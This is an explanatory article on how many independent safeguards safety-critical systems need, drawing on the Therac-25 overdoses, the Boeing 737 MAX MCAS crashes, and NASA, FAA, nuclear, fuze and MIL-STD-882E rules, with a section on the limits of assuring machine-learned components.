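# How many independent safeguards an AI-enabled safety-critical system needs

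## What safeguards are and why they are counted

A safeguard is any person, device or software element that can stop a failure from becoming harm. Designers of aircraft, nuclear plants, weapons and medical machines seldom rely on a single safeguard against a danger that could kill. They design the system so that several separate failures must happen before anyone is harmed, and they count those failures. A reviewer can check the count against a drawing, but nobody can accurately measure the chance that a particular program contains a fatal mistake. Agencies and standards bodies have turned the count into rules, often with a minimum number for each grade of harm. Counting works well for switches and valves, less well for software, and even less well for machine learning, because a component that learned its behavior from data can be wrong in ways that an inspector cannot find by examining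 it.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It aimed a beam of electrons at shallow tumors, or converted the beam into X rays to reach deeper ones. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current because a cone-shaped filter absorbed most of the beam. A turntable rotated the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine ran at X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing weakened the beam before it reached the patient.

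*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct a series of overdoses from a radiation therapy machine. The older Therac-20 also had a computer, but it kept independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. An interlock is a safeguard that blocks a hazardous action unless a stated condition holds, such as the turntable being in the correct position. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, AECL, chose not to duplicate all of that hardware and relied on software for many of the checks. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from a fleet of eleven machines. One man in Tyler, Texas, was prescribed 180 rads, close to the typical single dose of about 200. He received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimeter across, and died five months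 later.

A software timing error led to the Tyler accidents. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program ignored edits for most of that time. A fast typist could finish the correction during this period. One part of the program then moved the turntable to the electron position while another left the beam at its X-ray settings, and apparently no check compared the two.

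The Therac-20 contained the same mistake. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began to practice on it. He found that the students' odd ways of editing were triggering the Tyler bug. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the error that killed two patients in Texas only blew fuses and tripped breakers in Chicago.

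### Hazard, fault and failure

The last of the six accidents, at Yakima, Washington, had a different cause, and it illustrates the difference between several terms that people often use interchangeably. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. Each pass through the setup routine added one to the counter, which could not hold a value above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. That defect was a fault, and it was present through thousands of treatments without causing harm.

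A failure occurs when a fault takes effect. ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical products, defines it as the end of a system's ability to perform a required function. At Yakima, the failure came when the operator pressed "set" just as the counter reached zero. The full beam came on while the turntable was in a position meant only for using an ordinary light to line up the patient. This was the hazard, which *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. The patient had been prescribed 86 rads in total and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

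Severity is the class of the worst credible harm, and "catastrophic" usually means death or loss of the system. Safeguards make that harm less frequent but don't change its severity. For example, interlocks can make an unspread X-ray-strength beam reach people less often, but the beam is just as deadly when it does.

"Inhibit" is a narrower term than "interlock". It means a physical break between an energy source and a hazardous function, such as an open switch or a closed valve. A software check is not an inhibit, because it only determines whether something else will close the switch. AECL's final repair plan added a hardware circuit that cut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse, whatever the software was doing, and a separate sensor for turntable position. A consultant to the clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, where the second accident took place, had recommended such a sensor in September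 1985, before four of the six accidents. But a safeguard counts only against the routes to harm that it blocks, and the sensor would probably not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position set by the corrected prescription but the beam settings were wrong.

### Random and systematic failure

Random failures have physical causes, such as wear, and occur at different times in identical units. Systematic failures come from a mistake in specification, design, code or training, and recur whenever their triggering conditions recur. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, explains that the difference mattered less for electromechanical systems because engineers could test them almost exhaustively and remove design errors before anyone used them. The remaining failures came from wear, so making a machine reliable came close to making it safe. Software does not wear out, so any fault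 in it was there from the start.

Duplicating a component protects well against wear. If a relay has one chance in 10,000 of sticking during a given hour, two relays have about one chance in 100 million of both sticking in that hour, provided no shared cause makes both stick. Duplicating a program protects against a design mistake only to the extent that the copies run under different conditions. Two copies of the Therac-25 software receiving the same keystrokes within the same eight seconds would have made the same error. The Yakima fault, however, depended on a counter's value at one instant, so a second copy started a moment earlier would probably have had a different count and performed the check.

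AECL confused the two kinds of failure. After the Hamilton overdose, its engineers suspected a passing fault in one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position, but they could not reproduce it. They redesigned the switch signals so that the position could still be read if any one switch broke, which is a sound remedy for random failure. AECL told hospitals that safety had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude". Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause. Yakima's machine received the modification in September 1985 and overdosed a patient that December, more than a year before the accident described above. The hospital's staff looked for other explanations, and even X-rayed her heating pad, partly because the manufacturer's figure seemed to rule out the machine.

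### What redundancy is for

Engineers add redundant parts to block a hazardous action, keep a needed function running, or detect an error. An arrangement that helps with one of these aims can have no effect on another, or make it harder to achieve.

NASA, the US space agency, distinguishes functions that "must work" from functions that "must not work". Opening a spacecraft's solar array is both, at different times. To prevent early opening, designers can put two switches in series, so that the array opens early only if both close by mistake. If each switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing by mistake, the chance that both do is 1 in a million. But both must also close when the array is due to open. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking open, the array fails to open about twice as often as it would with one switch. To make a function more likely to work when needed, designers instead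 put units in parallel, so that any one is enough. Nuclear plants use redundancy to make sure that protection acts when needed. *RIL-1101*, a document on hazards in their digital controls, concerns safety systems that sense plant conditions and act before the plant passes a limit. These systems are built from redundant components that are electrically isolated and physically separate.

Detection works by comparing one value with another, and a mismatch reveals an error but not which value is wrong. The Therac-25 compared the values the operator had set by hand in the treatment room with those typed at the console, and did not allow treatment until they matched. Operators complained that the typing took too long, so AECL let them copy the treatment-room values to the console with the return key, which meant the machine could be comparing a value with a copy of itself.

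The dose measurement failed more directly, because the chambers that measured the beam saturated under an overdose and gave a low reading. At Tyler, the console showed that only 6 of the 202 requested units had been delivered. The operator took this for an underdose and pressed the key to proceed. The beam hit the patient again as he tried to get off the table.

Detecting an error helps only if there is something safe to do next. A radiotherapy machine, for example, can stop the beam. A system is fail-safe if it enters a harmless state when something breaks. NASA requires that safety-critical software be able to put a system into a safe state and that no single software event be able to initiate an identified hazard. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine had a safe state, but operators could easily leave it. In response to many malfunctions, the machine only paused, and operators could resume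 treatment with one keystroke up to five times in a row.

An aircraft in flight has no safe state in which it can shut down. It must be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps performing the needed function after a failure, at least until it lands. Aviation rules define a catastrophic failure as one that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". A safeguard that only detects a problem and switches off the system flying the aircraft is therefore not enough, because another system must then take over.

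### The AND-gate

Engineers often draw the routes to harm as a fault tree, with the harm at the top and its causes branching below. An OR-gate joins causes any one of which is enough. An AND-gate joins causes that must all occur together, and each safeguard adds one more condition to it, namely its own failure. For two safeguards, A and B:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

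If A's failure doesn't change the chance that B fails, the last term is P(B fails), and the probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software check misses a misplaced turntable once in 1,000 occasions, and a separate switch wired into the beam's power supply misses it once in 10,000. If these failures are independent, both miss it once in 10 million occasions. If the turntable is out of place ten times a year, the beam gets through about once in a million years. Suppose instead that a shared cause disables the switch in 1 of every 100 cases where the software check has failed. The system still has two safeguards, but the beam now gets through about 100 times as often.

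Aviation shows most clearly why multiplying the failure probabilities of independent safeguards is attractive. A catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain why testing alone cannot establish that. With no other information, a run of failure-free hours gives roughly even odds of another run of the same length, so the test would have to last a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. If the system failed only when two independent channels failed in the same hour, each channel would need a failure probability of only about 3 in 100,000 per hour, which under the same rule takes less than four years of testing. Nearly all of that reduction depends on the channels failing independently, which four years of testing cannot confirm.

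AECL's calculation went wrong at an earlier step, when the company chose what to include in the fault tree. Its 1983 analysis gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justification, and explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on software safety, Leveson guesses that the five orders of magnitude came from someone taking the typical failure probability of a small switch, 10⁻⁵, and combining it through an AND-gate with the other interlocks. She objects that such analyses repeatedly assume independence and omit factors that are hard to quantify, which may matter more than everything they include.

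A later, more careful AECL analysis treated any combination of software faults as a single event. If software had started a problem, the analysis gave other software no credit for containing it. Credit is the amount of risk reduction that a safety argument may claim for a safeguard. Under that rule, twenty checks inside one program add nothing to the count once the program has gone wrong. NASA uses similar logic to decide how much analysis a software function needs. The function usually needs little if two mechanical controls also guard against the hazard, and much more if the software operates several of the hazard's inhibits.

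### What is different about a learned component

The Yakima fault could be found by reading the program. Once AECL's engineers looked there instead of at the hardware, they identified the counter, and the repair was to set it to a fixed nonzero value each time instead of adding one. Conventional assurance depends on this kind of reading. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a failure-free test run on its own supports a prediction of failure-free operation for an equal length of time. With strong prior confidence that the system contains no faults, the same run supports a prediction about ten times as long. That confidence has to come from near-complete understanding of how the system works.

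A learned component is a function whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from explicitly written rules. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data are in effect its specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every camera image paired with every laser scanner reading. Where there are no examples, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Smoothness is hard to ensure for some algorithms.

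A machine-learned component can be wrong even when nothing is broken and the code has no mistakes. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to be relying on snow in the background. That pattern held in its training pictures, and the training procedure had worked as designed. Such errors are systematic. They recur whenever the conditions do, and an identical copy of the system will normally make the same error on the same picture. There is no particular place to look for the error, as there would be in a conventional program, because a deep neural network has millions or billions of numerical weights and no single one represents snow.

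Mathematical proof gives limited help. Some methods can prove that certain small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer, but the National Academies describe them as highly restrictive and unable to scale to large networks. It is also unclear how to write a formal requirement that an image contains a car. Verification therefore relies on testing, which has the limits described above, and conditions in use may also drift from test conditions.

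AECL met a milder form of this problem in 1987. A consultant inspected the Therac-25's code and found no path to error in the functions that controlled scanning and energy selection, but the code was so tangled that the inspection could not give high confidence in them. AECL fitted interlocks for both functions that did not depend on the computer. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting learned components as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler guards that engineers can fully understand. A switch can detect a turntable's position, but it cannot detect a pedestrian in the road, so a guard that must do so may need a learned component of its own.

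## Rules that fix a minimum number of safeguards

Several fields have rules that set a minimum number of safeguards, but they count different things. NASA counts inhibits and failures, the US military counts the safety features in a fuze, and nuclear regulators count failed components. Aircraft regulators combine a count with a limit on probability. Chemical engineers usually start from a tolerable frequency of accidents and work out how many safeguards they need to reach it. The required number usually depends on how bad a failure could be, so engineers who misjudge that will also get the number wrong.

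### NASA's inhibits and failure tolerance

NASA's 1989 safety rules for Space Shuttle payloads, NSTS 1700.7B, based the number of failures a payload had to tolerate on the severity of the possible harm. A critical hazard, such as a non-disabling injury or damage to Shuttle equipment, had to stay under control after any one failure or operator error, and a catastrophic hazard after any two. NASA calls this property failure tolerance, which here means avoiding the hazard, whether or not the payload still works.

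For a function that must not work at the wrong time, the rules required two independent inhibits if it could cause a critical hazard and three if it could cause a catastrophic one. Suppose a satellite in the cargo bay has a rocket motor, with three switches between the battery and the igniter serving as inhibits. If any two close by mistake, the motor still does not fire. NASA also required monitoring of at least two of the three inhibits, because a switch could otherwise close unnoticed and leave fewer inhibits in place.

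NASA later lowered the minimum for spacecraft that carry people. Its 2005 human-rating rules required them to tolerate any two failures without a death or permanent disability, but a 2008 revision required them to tolerate only one. The later standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, still requires a space system to provide "at least single failure tolerance to catastrophic events", as quoted in NASA's handbook page *Single Failure Tolerance*. Designers use safety analysis to decide whether a hazard needs more failure tolerance, and whether the backup should be similar to the primary system or different from it.

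NASA gives two main reasons for this approach. Every spacecraft has limits on mass, volume, schedule and cost, so designers have to choose where extra failure tolerance will do the most good. Redundancy also does not always help, since even dissimilar backups fail together if their power runs through a single conduit that is cut. NASA's example of a useful backup is the Russian Soyuz capsule, which can return on a simpler ballistic path if its main attitude control fails. The disadvantage of the newer rule is that reviewers have to judge the analysis that led to the number of safeguards, rather than just check that there are three.

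A software fault can disable every computer running the same program at once, so NASA accepts a dissimilar backup as a remedy. It also treats a system with no redundancy as failure tolerant if the software can recover before the hazard takes effect. For example, a 20-second restart could satisfy the rule if the crew has a minute before then. If neither remedy is practical, the supplier must ask NASA to accept the risk for that specific hazard.

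Some parts, such as a spacecraft's hull, can't sensibly be given a backup. NASA exempts primary structure and pressure vessel walls from failure tolerance requirements if designers follow approved standards and strength margins. The space safety association IAASS (2018) also treats failure tolerance and "Design for Minimum Risk" as separate approaches in its safety standard. NASA does not accept Design for Minimum Risk as a control for software common-mode failures, although good design work can support a request for an exception.

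### Two safety features in a fuze

A fuze sets off a munition, and it must not do so while soldiers are carrying or loading the munition. According to NDIA's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a presentation from a US defense industry association, fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to going off by accident. Fuzes of the Second World War were the first required to detect two independent environmental conditions before arming.

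The US military's current standard, *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming on its own. Different physical conditions must release them. In an artillery shell, for example, the acceleration of firing can release one feature and the shell's spin can release the other. A dropped shell gets a sharp jolt but does not spin thousands of times a minute, so the second feature should still hold.

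The fuze standard also limits how often this protection may fail. Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous edition, the safety system could fail in no more than one fuze in a million before anyone intentionally started the arming sequence. For munitions fired from a tube, no more than one in ten thousand could arm unintentionally before leaving the tube. NDIA slides from 2012 on the planned Revision F called for designs that "minimize the potential for common cause failures", along with fault-tree analysis and tests of subverted safety features.

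### Nuclear plants and industrial controls

The nuclear single-failure criterion mainly protects functions that must work, such as shutting down a reactor. US regulations define a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its intended safety function. If one occurrence disables several components, that still counts as a single failure. Criterion 21 in Appendix A of 10 CFR Part 50 requires enough redundancy and independence that "no single failure results in loss of the protection function".

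The same criterion covers maintenance. Taking a channel out of service must not remove the minimum redundancy, unless the operator can show acceptable reliability in some other way. Two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor, satisfy the criterion while both are in service. If a technician removes one for testing, a failure of the other would disable the protection. Many plants use four channels and shut down when any two send a shutdown signal. With one channel out for testing and another broken, the remaining two can still shut down the reactor. When all four are in service, a false signal from just one does not shut down the plant.

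IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses a measure called hardware fault tolerance. A value of N means that N + 1 faults could cause the loss of the safety function. A single controller has a value of zero. Two controllers have a value of one if either can shut down the machine, but zero if both must agree to shut it down.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sets the required hardware fault tolerance according to the safety integrity level (SIL) and the safe failure fraction. The SIL runs from 1 to 4 and rises with the risk reduction that the system must provide. The safe failure fraction is the share of hardware failures that either have a safe effect or are detected by the equipment's own diagnostics. For complex electronics at SIL 3, the main route in the standard requires a hardware fault tolerance of two when the fraction is between 60% and 90%, one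 when it is between 90% and 99%, and zero when it is 99% or more. Better diagnostics can therefore replace redundant hardware. This calculation covers only random hardware failures, and IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures through separate development requirements.

### The transport-aircraft rule

The main rule for systems on large passenger aircraft is section 25.1309 of the US regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised in 2024. The table below combines the limits in the revised rule with the numerical guidance the FAA published alongside it.

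| Severity | Typical effect | Highest accepted average probability per flight hour | Does the rule ban a single cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra crew workload, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | No |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | No |
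| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | Yes |

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not "result from a single failure". If the failure of one valve could destroy the airplane, a calculated failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would not normally be enough to comply. Designers must assume that any single element will fail during a flight, however unlikely that may be. The FAA's guidance for the rule, *AC 25.1309-1B*, allows rare exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen.

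The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. The aircraft maker Bombardier wanted to limit the definition to failures of one part, arguing that most single failures affect only one. The FAA refused because the narrower wording would have lost the connection with common-cause failures. Two computers therefore do not satisfy the ban if the same power surge can destroy both.

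The one-in-a-billion limit came from a fairly rough calculation. In the 1960s, British regulators working on the Concorde supersonic airliner put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of these accidents, so the systems together should cause fewer than one per 10 million hours. They later assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

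10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition

If an airplane had 1,000 such conditions and each just met the limit, the total would be ten times the original allowance. The FAA has kept the limit because experience with it, combined with fail-safe design, has been acceptable. It also warns that the limit is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

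### Failures that nobody notices

A latent failure is one that triggers no warning and goes unnoticed when it occurs. Suppose an airplane has a main valve and a backup, and the backup sticks without anyone noticing. Every later flight then depends on the main valve alone, even though the airplane was designed with two. Before 2024, the US rule could allow this if the average probability of failure was low enough.

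Designs with the same average catastrophe rate can carry very different risks. In one hypothetical design, the main part fails once in 10,000 hours, and the backup has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed. Multiplying these gives an average of one catastrophe in a billion hours, but an airplane whose backup has failed has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe in every hour it flies. In another design, the main part fails once in 100 million hours, but the backup has already failed on one airplane in ten. The average is again one catastrophe in a billion hours, even though a tenth of the fleet has only one working safeguard.

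The revised FAA rule restricts both designs. It applies three conditions when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight:

- The maker must show that adding further fault tolerance would be impractical.
- After any single latent failure, the remaining chance of catastrophe must be "remote", which the FAA's guidance puts at about 10⁻⁵ or less per flight hour.
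- For each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The one-in-a-billion limit applies in addition to these conditions. A design that only just met the second and third conditions would have a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times too high. To meet the limit when the hidden failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, the active failure can occur only about once in a million hours.

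The new rule makes the necessary maintenance checks a mandatory part of the airplane's airworthiness limits, because the chance that a backup works when needed depends on how often it is inspected. A backup that fails silently about once in a million hours has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken after 1,000 hours without a check. If mechanics checked it only every 10,000 hours, that chance would rise to about 1 in 100 by the end of the interval.

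A wider provision covers latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. Makers must eliminate them where practical, or minimize how long they stay hidden. The FAA had proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000 for these failures too. Garmin, an avionics company, objected that the limit would apply even if three, four or five failures had to combine to cause harm. The FAA moved that limit into guidance. It also exempted systems from the provision if they still meet the limits for catastrophic and hazardous conditions when the analyst assumes that the hidden failure has already happened.

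### Layer-of-protection analysis

Chemical companies often use layer-of-protection analysis to decide how many safeguards a process needs. The analyst picks an event that could start an accident, estimates how often it happens, and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each protection layer fails when needed. A layer counts only if it is independent of the starting event and the other layers, it would work against that particular accident, and the company can check its performance.

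Take a vessel whose pressure controller fails once in ten years. This example uses illustrative numbers. If nobody responds, the vessel will burst and could kill a worker. An operator who hears a separate pressure alarm fails to act in 1 of 10 cases, and a relief valve fails to open in 1 of 100. The expected frequency of bursting is:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years

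If the company accepts such an accident no more than once in 100,000 years, it must reduce the risk by another factor of ten. An automatic shutdown system that fails no more than once in ten demands would be just enough. The company would then have three layers, a number that was calculated rather than fixed in advance.

If the alarm uses the same pressure sensor as the controller and that sensor failed, the operator would hear nothing, so the alarm gets no credit. With the relief valve alone, an accident would happen once in 1,000 years, and the shutdown system must now provide a factor of 100. The original design with the separate alarm would also need a further factor of 100 if the burst could kill ten people and the company therefore tolerated it only once in a million years.

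### What a count or a probability leaves out

A reviewer can count safeguards without knowing how often each one fails, but the count doesn't show how reliable they are. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in ten demands will fail together once in 100 demands. A single safeguard that fails once in 1,000 demands fails a tenth as often as the pair, yet a rule requiring two safeguards would reject it and accept the pair.

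A probability would rank those designs correctly if the estimates were right. The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are usually not precise enough for accurate estimates, and it accepts a calculated result up to three times the stated limit as "on the order of" one in a billion. A mistake in the analysis can cause an error much larger than that threefold margin. If a calculation gives one failure in a billion hours, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it overlooks something and the true rate is one in 100,000, that chance adds 10⁻⁸ per hour to the expected rate, ten times the calculated figure. A second safeguard helps if the overlooked cause does not disable it as well.

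Design mistakes fit poorly into either method. The FAA's aircraft guidance calls a mistake in requirements or design an "error", which can cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Its probability figures are for hazards that engineers can control statistically. To find errors in complex systems, it relies on structured development and checking, and it requires more of this work when the consequences are worse. Similarly, the FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021), guidance for commercial space launches, defines hardware risk using probability and consequence, but for computing systems it replaces probability with how much the system contributes to causing or preventing the hazard. The US military's software categories take a related approach.

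Using both methods avoids some of the weaknesses of each. The FAA combines them for jammed flight controls, but doesn't require a full probability calculation because it considers numerical estimates of jams impractical. The maker must assume that the jam has happened and show that the airplane can still fly and land safely. Any additional failures that would prevent this must have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 or less.

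Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust to slow an airplane after landing. A maker can address the severity of an in-flight opening by showing that the airplane remains controllable, or address its probability by treating the opening as catastrophic and showing that it meets the rule for catastrophic failures. A commenter opposed the second option and cited three recent incidents as in-flight openings. The FAA replied that none of the reversers had deployed. In each case, either the warning was false or the primary lock failed and the secondary lock held the door after it moved slightly. Those lock failures support having a second lock, but they also show that first locks fail in service, so the second lock's quality matters.

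### Severity and the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers put a failure of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) in a severity class that did not require a second safeguard. MCAS was flight-control software that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. The airplane had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

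Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers. That version acted only when both the angle of attack and acceleration readings were high, and it could move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It also removed the need for the acceleration reading, so a false reading from one sensor could now trigger a much larger movement.

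Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognize the problem and counter it with the controls. For a "major" failure, the rule did not prohibit designs in which a single fault could cause it, and it accepted a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 hours. If Boeing had classified the activation as catastrophic, the rule would have banned a design in which one bad sensor could cause it. Indonesian investigators found that the "major" classification also exempted Boeing from the more rigorous failure analyses required for worse outcomes.

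Pilots were therefore acting as the second safeguard, but the classification did not require Boeing to show how reliable they would be. The FAA's current guidance allows manufacturers to take credit for pilots' actions if the actions do not require exceptional skill and the credit is consistent with service experience. It also says that assessing flight-crew errors numerically is not currently feasible.

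On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A replacement angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high, which caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. The previous evening, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same airplane and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moved the tail. The human safeguard therefore prevented a crash on only one of the two flights. On March 10, 2019, another false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

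The US board found that Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots responded to an unintended MCAS movement, but had not included the other warnings that a faulty sensor would produce. On the accident flights, the pilots also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The Indonesian investigators listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor as a contributing factor. They also found that Boeing had considered repeated activations no worse than a single activation, because it expected pilots to correct the airplane fully each time.

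The FAA required changes to MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, before the airplane could return to service in November 2020. The flight-control software now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. The software doesn't have to identify the faulty sensor, because pilots can fly the airplane safely without MCAS. MCAS also acts only once each time it detects a high angle of attack, and it can move the tail only as far as pilots can counter with the control column alone.

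## Control entities and interlocks in US military software safety

The rules for spacecraft, fuzes and aircraft set a required number of safeguards, a limit on probability, or both. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general safety standard, sets neither for a software function. Engineers instead record how much control the software has over a hazard and what could stop that hazard, which determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. Adding safeguards can reduce that work.

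### From a function to a list of tasks

The process in the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012) begins with a functional hazard analysis. Engineers divide the system into components, list what each one does, and work out what would happen if it stopped working, worked badly, or acted at the wrong time or in the wrong order. They also decide whether hardware, software or a person will perform each function. For example, one function of a hypothetical naval gun is to fire, and if it fires while a sailor is in front of the barrel, the sailor will probably die.

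This analysis is an optional task, required only if the contract specifies it. The severity classes and software tables that follow apply to every contract that invokes the standard, unless the military approves modified versions.

Engineers next assign a severity to the accident. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical accident could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in the hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal and negligible accidents involve lesser injuries and losses. The crash of an expensive drone in an empty desert can be in the same class as a gun accident that kills a sailor.

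Each software function that affects safety then gets a software control category, which describes how much authority the software has over the hazard. The examples below are for the naval gun.

| Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | Fires the gun as soon as it identifies a target |
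| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Starts a 20-second countdown that separate safety circuits can stop |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that a control entity must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with redundant and independent protection in both cases | Requests firing, but an officer must close a key and separate switches can break the firing circuit |
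| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information, but no operator has to act on it to avoid an accident | Counts rounds fired to help the crew plan maintenance |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety-significant information | Prints the crew's training schedule |

The severity and the category together give a software criticality index, where 1 is the most critical:

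| Severity | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 | Category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Critical | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Negligible | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum set of analysis and test tasks. At index 1, engineers must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 they can leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also leave out the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of these tasks.

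In the catastrophic row, category 2 requires the same work as category 1, so a gun with a countdown that other equipment can stop needs as much analysis as one that fires immediately. Category 3 removes code analysis from the minimum, though it is the task most likely to find a mistake like the Therac-25's counter fault. A program then relies on in-depth testing to find such a mistake, and on the other mechanisms to contain it if testing misses it.

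MIL-STD-882E records severity separately from the chance to intervene, whereas Boeing counted on the pilots' response when it chose a severity class for MCAS on the 737 MAX. Under the standard, if engineers had recognized that a false activation could kill, the pilots' response could at most have moved the software from control category 1 to category 2, and its criticality index would have stayed at 1.

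### When the tasks are not done

If a program omits required tasks or leaves them unfinished, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal request to accept the risk. A representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

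A military program can therefore field autonomous software that could kill, without having analyzed its code, if the responsible official accepts a high risk. An aircraft maker has no equivalent choice, because the FAA bans single failures that cause a catastrophe. According to Department of Defense guidance, a low index number means that the program should spend more on analyzing and testing the software design, not that the design is unacceptable.

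The standard describes the tasks in only a few lines. The Department of Defense's 344-page *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) has far more detail, but Smith (2017) reported in *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook Implementation Guide* that programs new to software safety struggled to extract the methods they needed from the handbook. A shorter guide, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), divides the work into 13 tasks. It allows programs to change the detailed list for each level of rigor if both the buyer and the developer approve, so two programs with the same index may check their software differently.

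### What "redundant fault tolerant" requires

Only Category 3 has a name that refers to redundancy. Its definition depends on several terms that the standard never defines, including "control entity" and "independent", so engineers have to infer what these terms mean from their use in the categories.

In category 3, the software's command needs "a control entity to complete the command function". Elsewhere in the categories, a control entity detects a problem, receives a warning or responds to it. Those descriptions suit a human operator, but the wording does not exclude a device or another computer. The command must have no effect until the control entity takes a separate action. An officer who closes a firing key meets this condition, but a relay that passes on every command it receives does not, because it adds no decision.

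A person who completes a command can provide almost no protection if the information behind the decision is wrong, as it was for the Therac-25's operator at Tyler. The category 3 definition addresses this by assuming "redundant sources of safety-significant information". The naval officer's key adds more protection if the officer can see the area in front of the barrel directly than if the officer can see it only on a screen run by the software that requested firing.

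The definition also calls for "redundant, independent fault tolerant mechanisms". The plural implies at least two. They must prevent the hazard when the software fails, malfunctions or degrades, so the software's failure must not disable them. Redundancy means one should still work if another breaks. Two switches on the gun that send their signals through the firing computer would protect against a broken switch but not against a faulty program. Wiring them directly into the firing circuit could protect against either fault, unless something else they share, such as a mounting bracket, makes them fail together.

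The mechanisms must cover "each defined hazardous condition". A gate switch and a pressure mat might both stop the gun when a sailor is in front of it, but neither would stop it from firing into the ship's own mast. That condition needs its own mechanisms, such as switches that open when the barrel points at the mast. If the analysts never considered that the gun could hit the mast, this is not a defined condition, and they could still place the software in category 3 with no protection against it.

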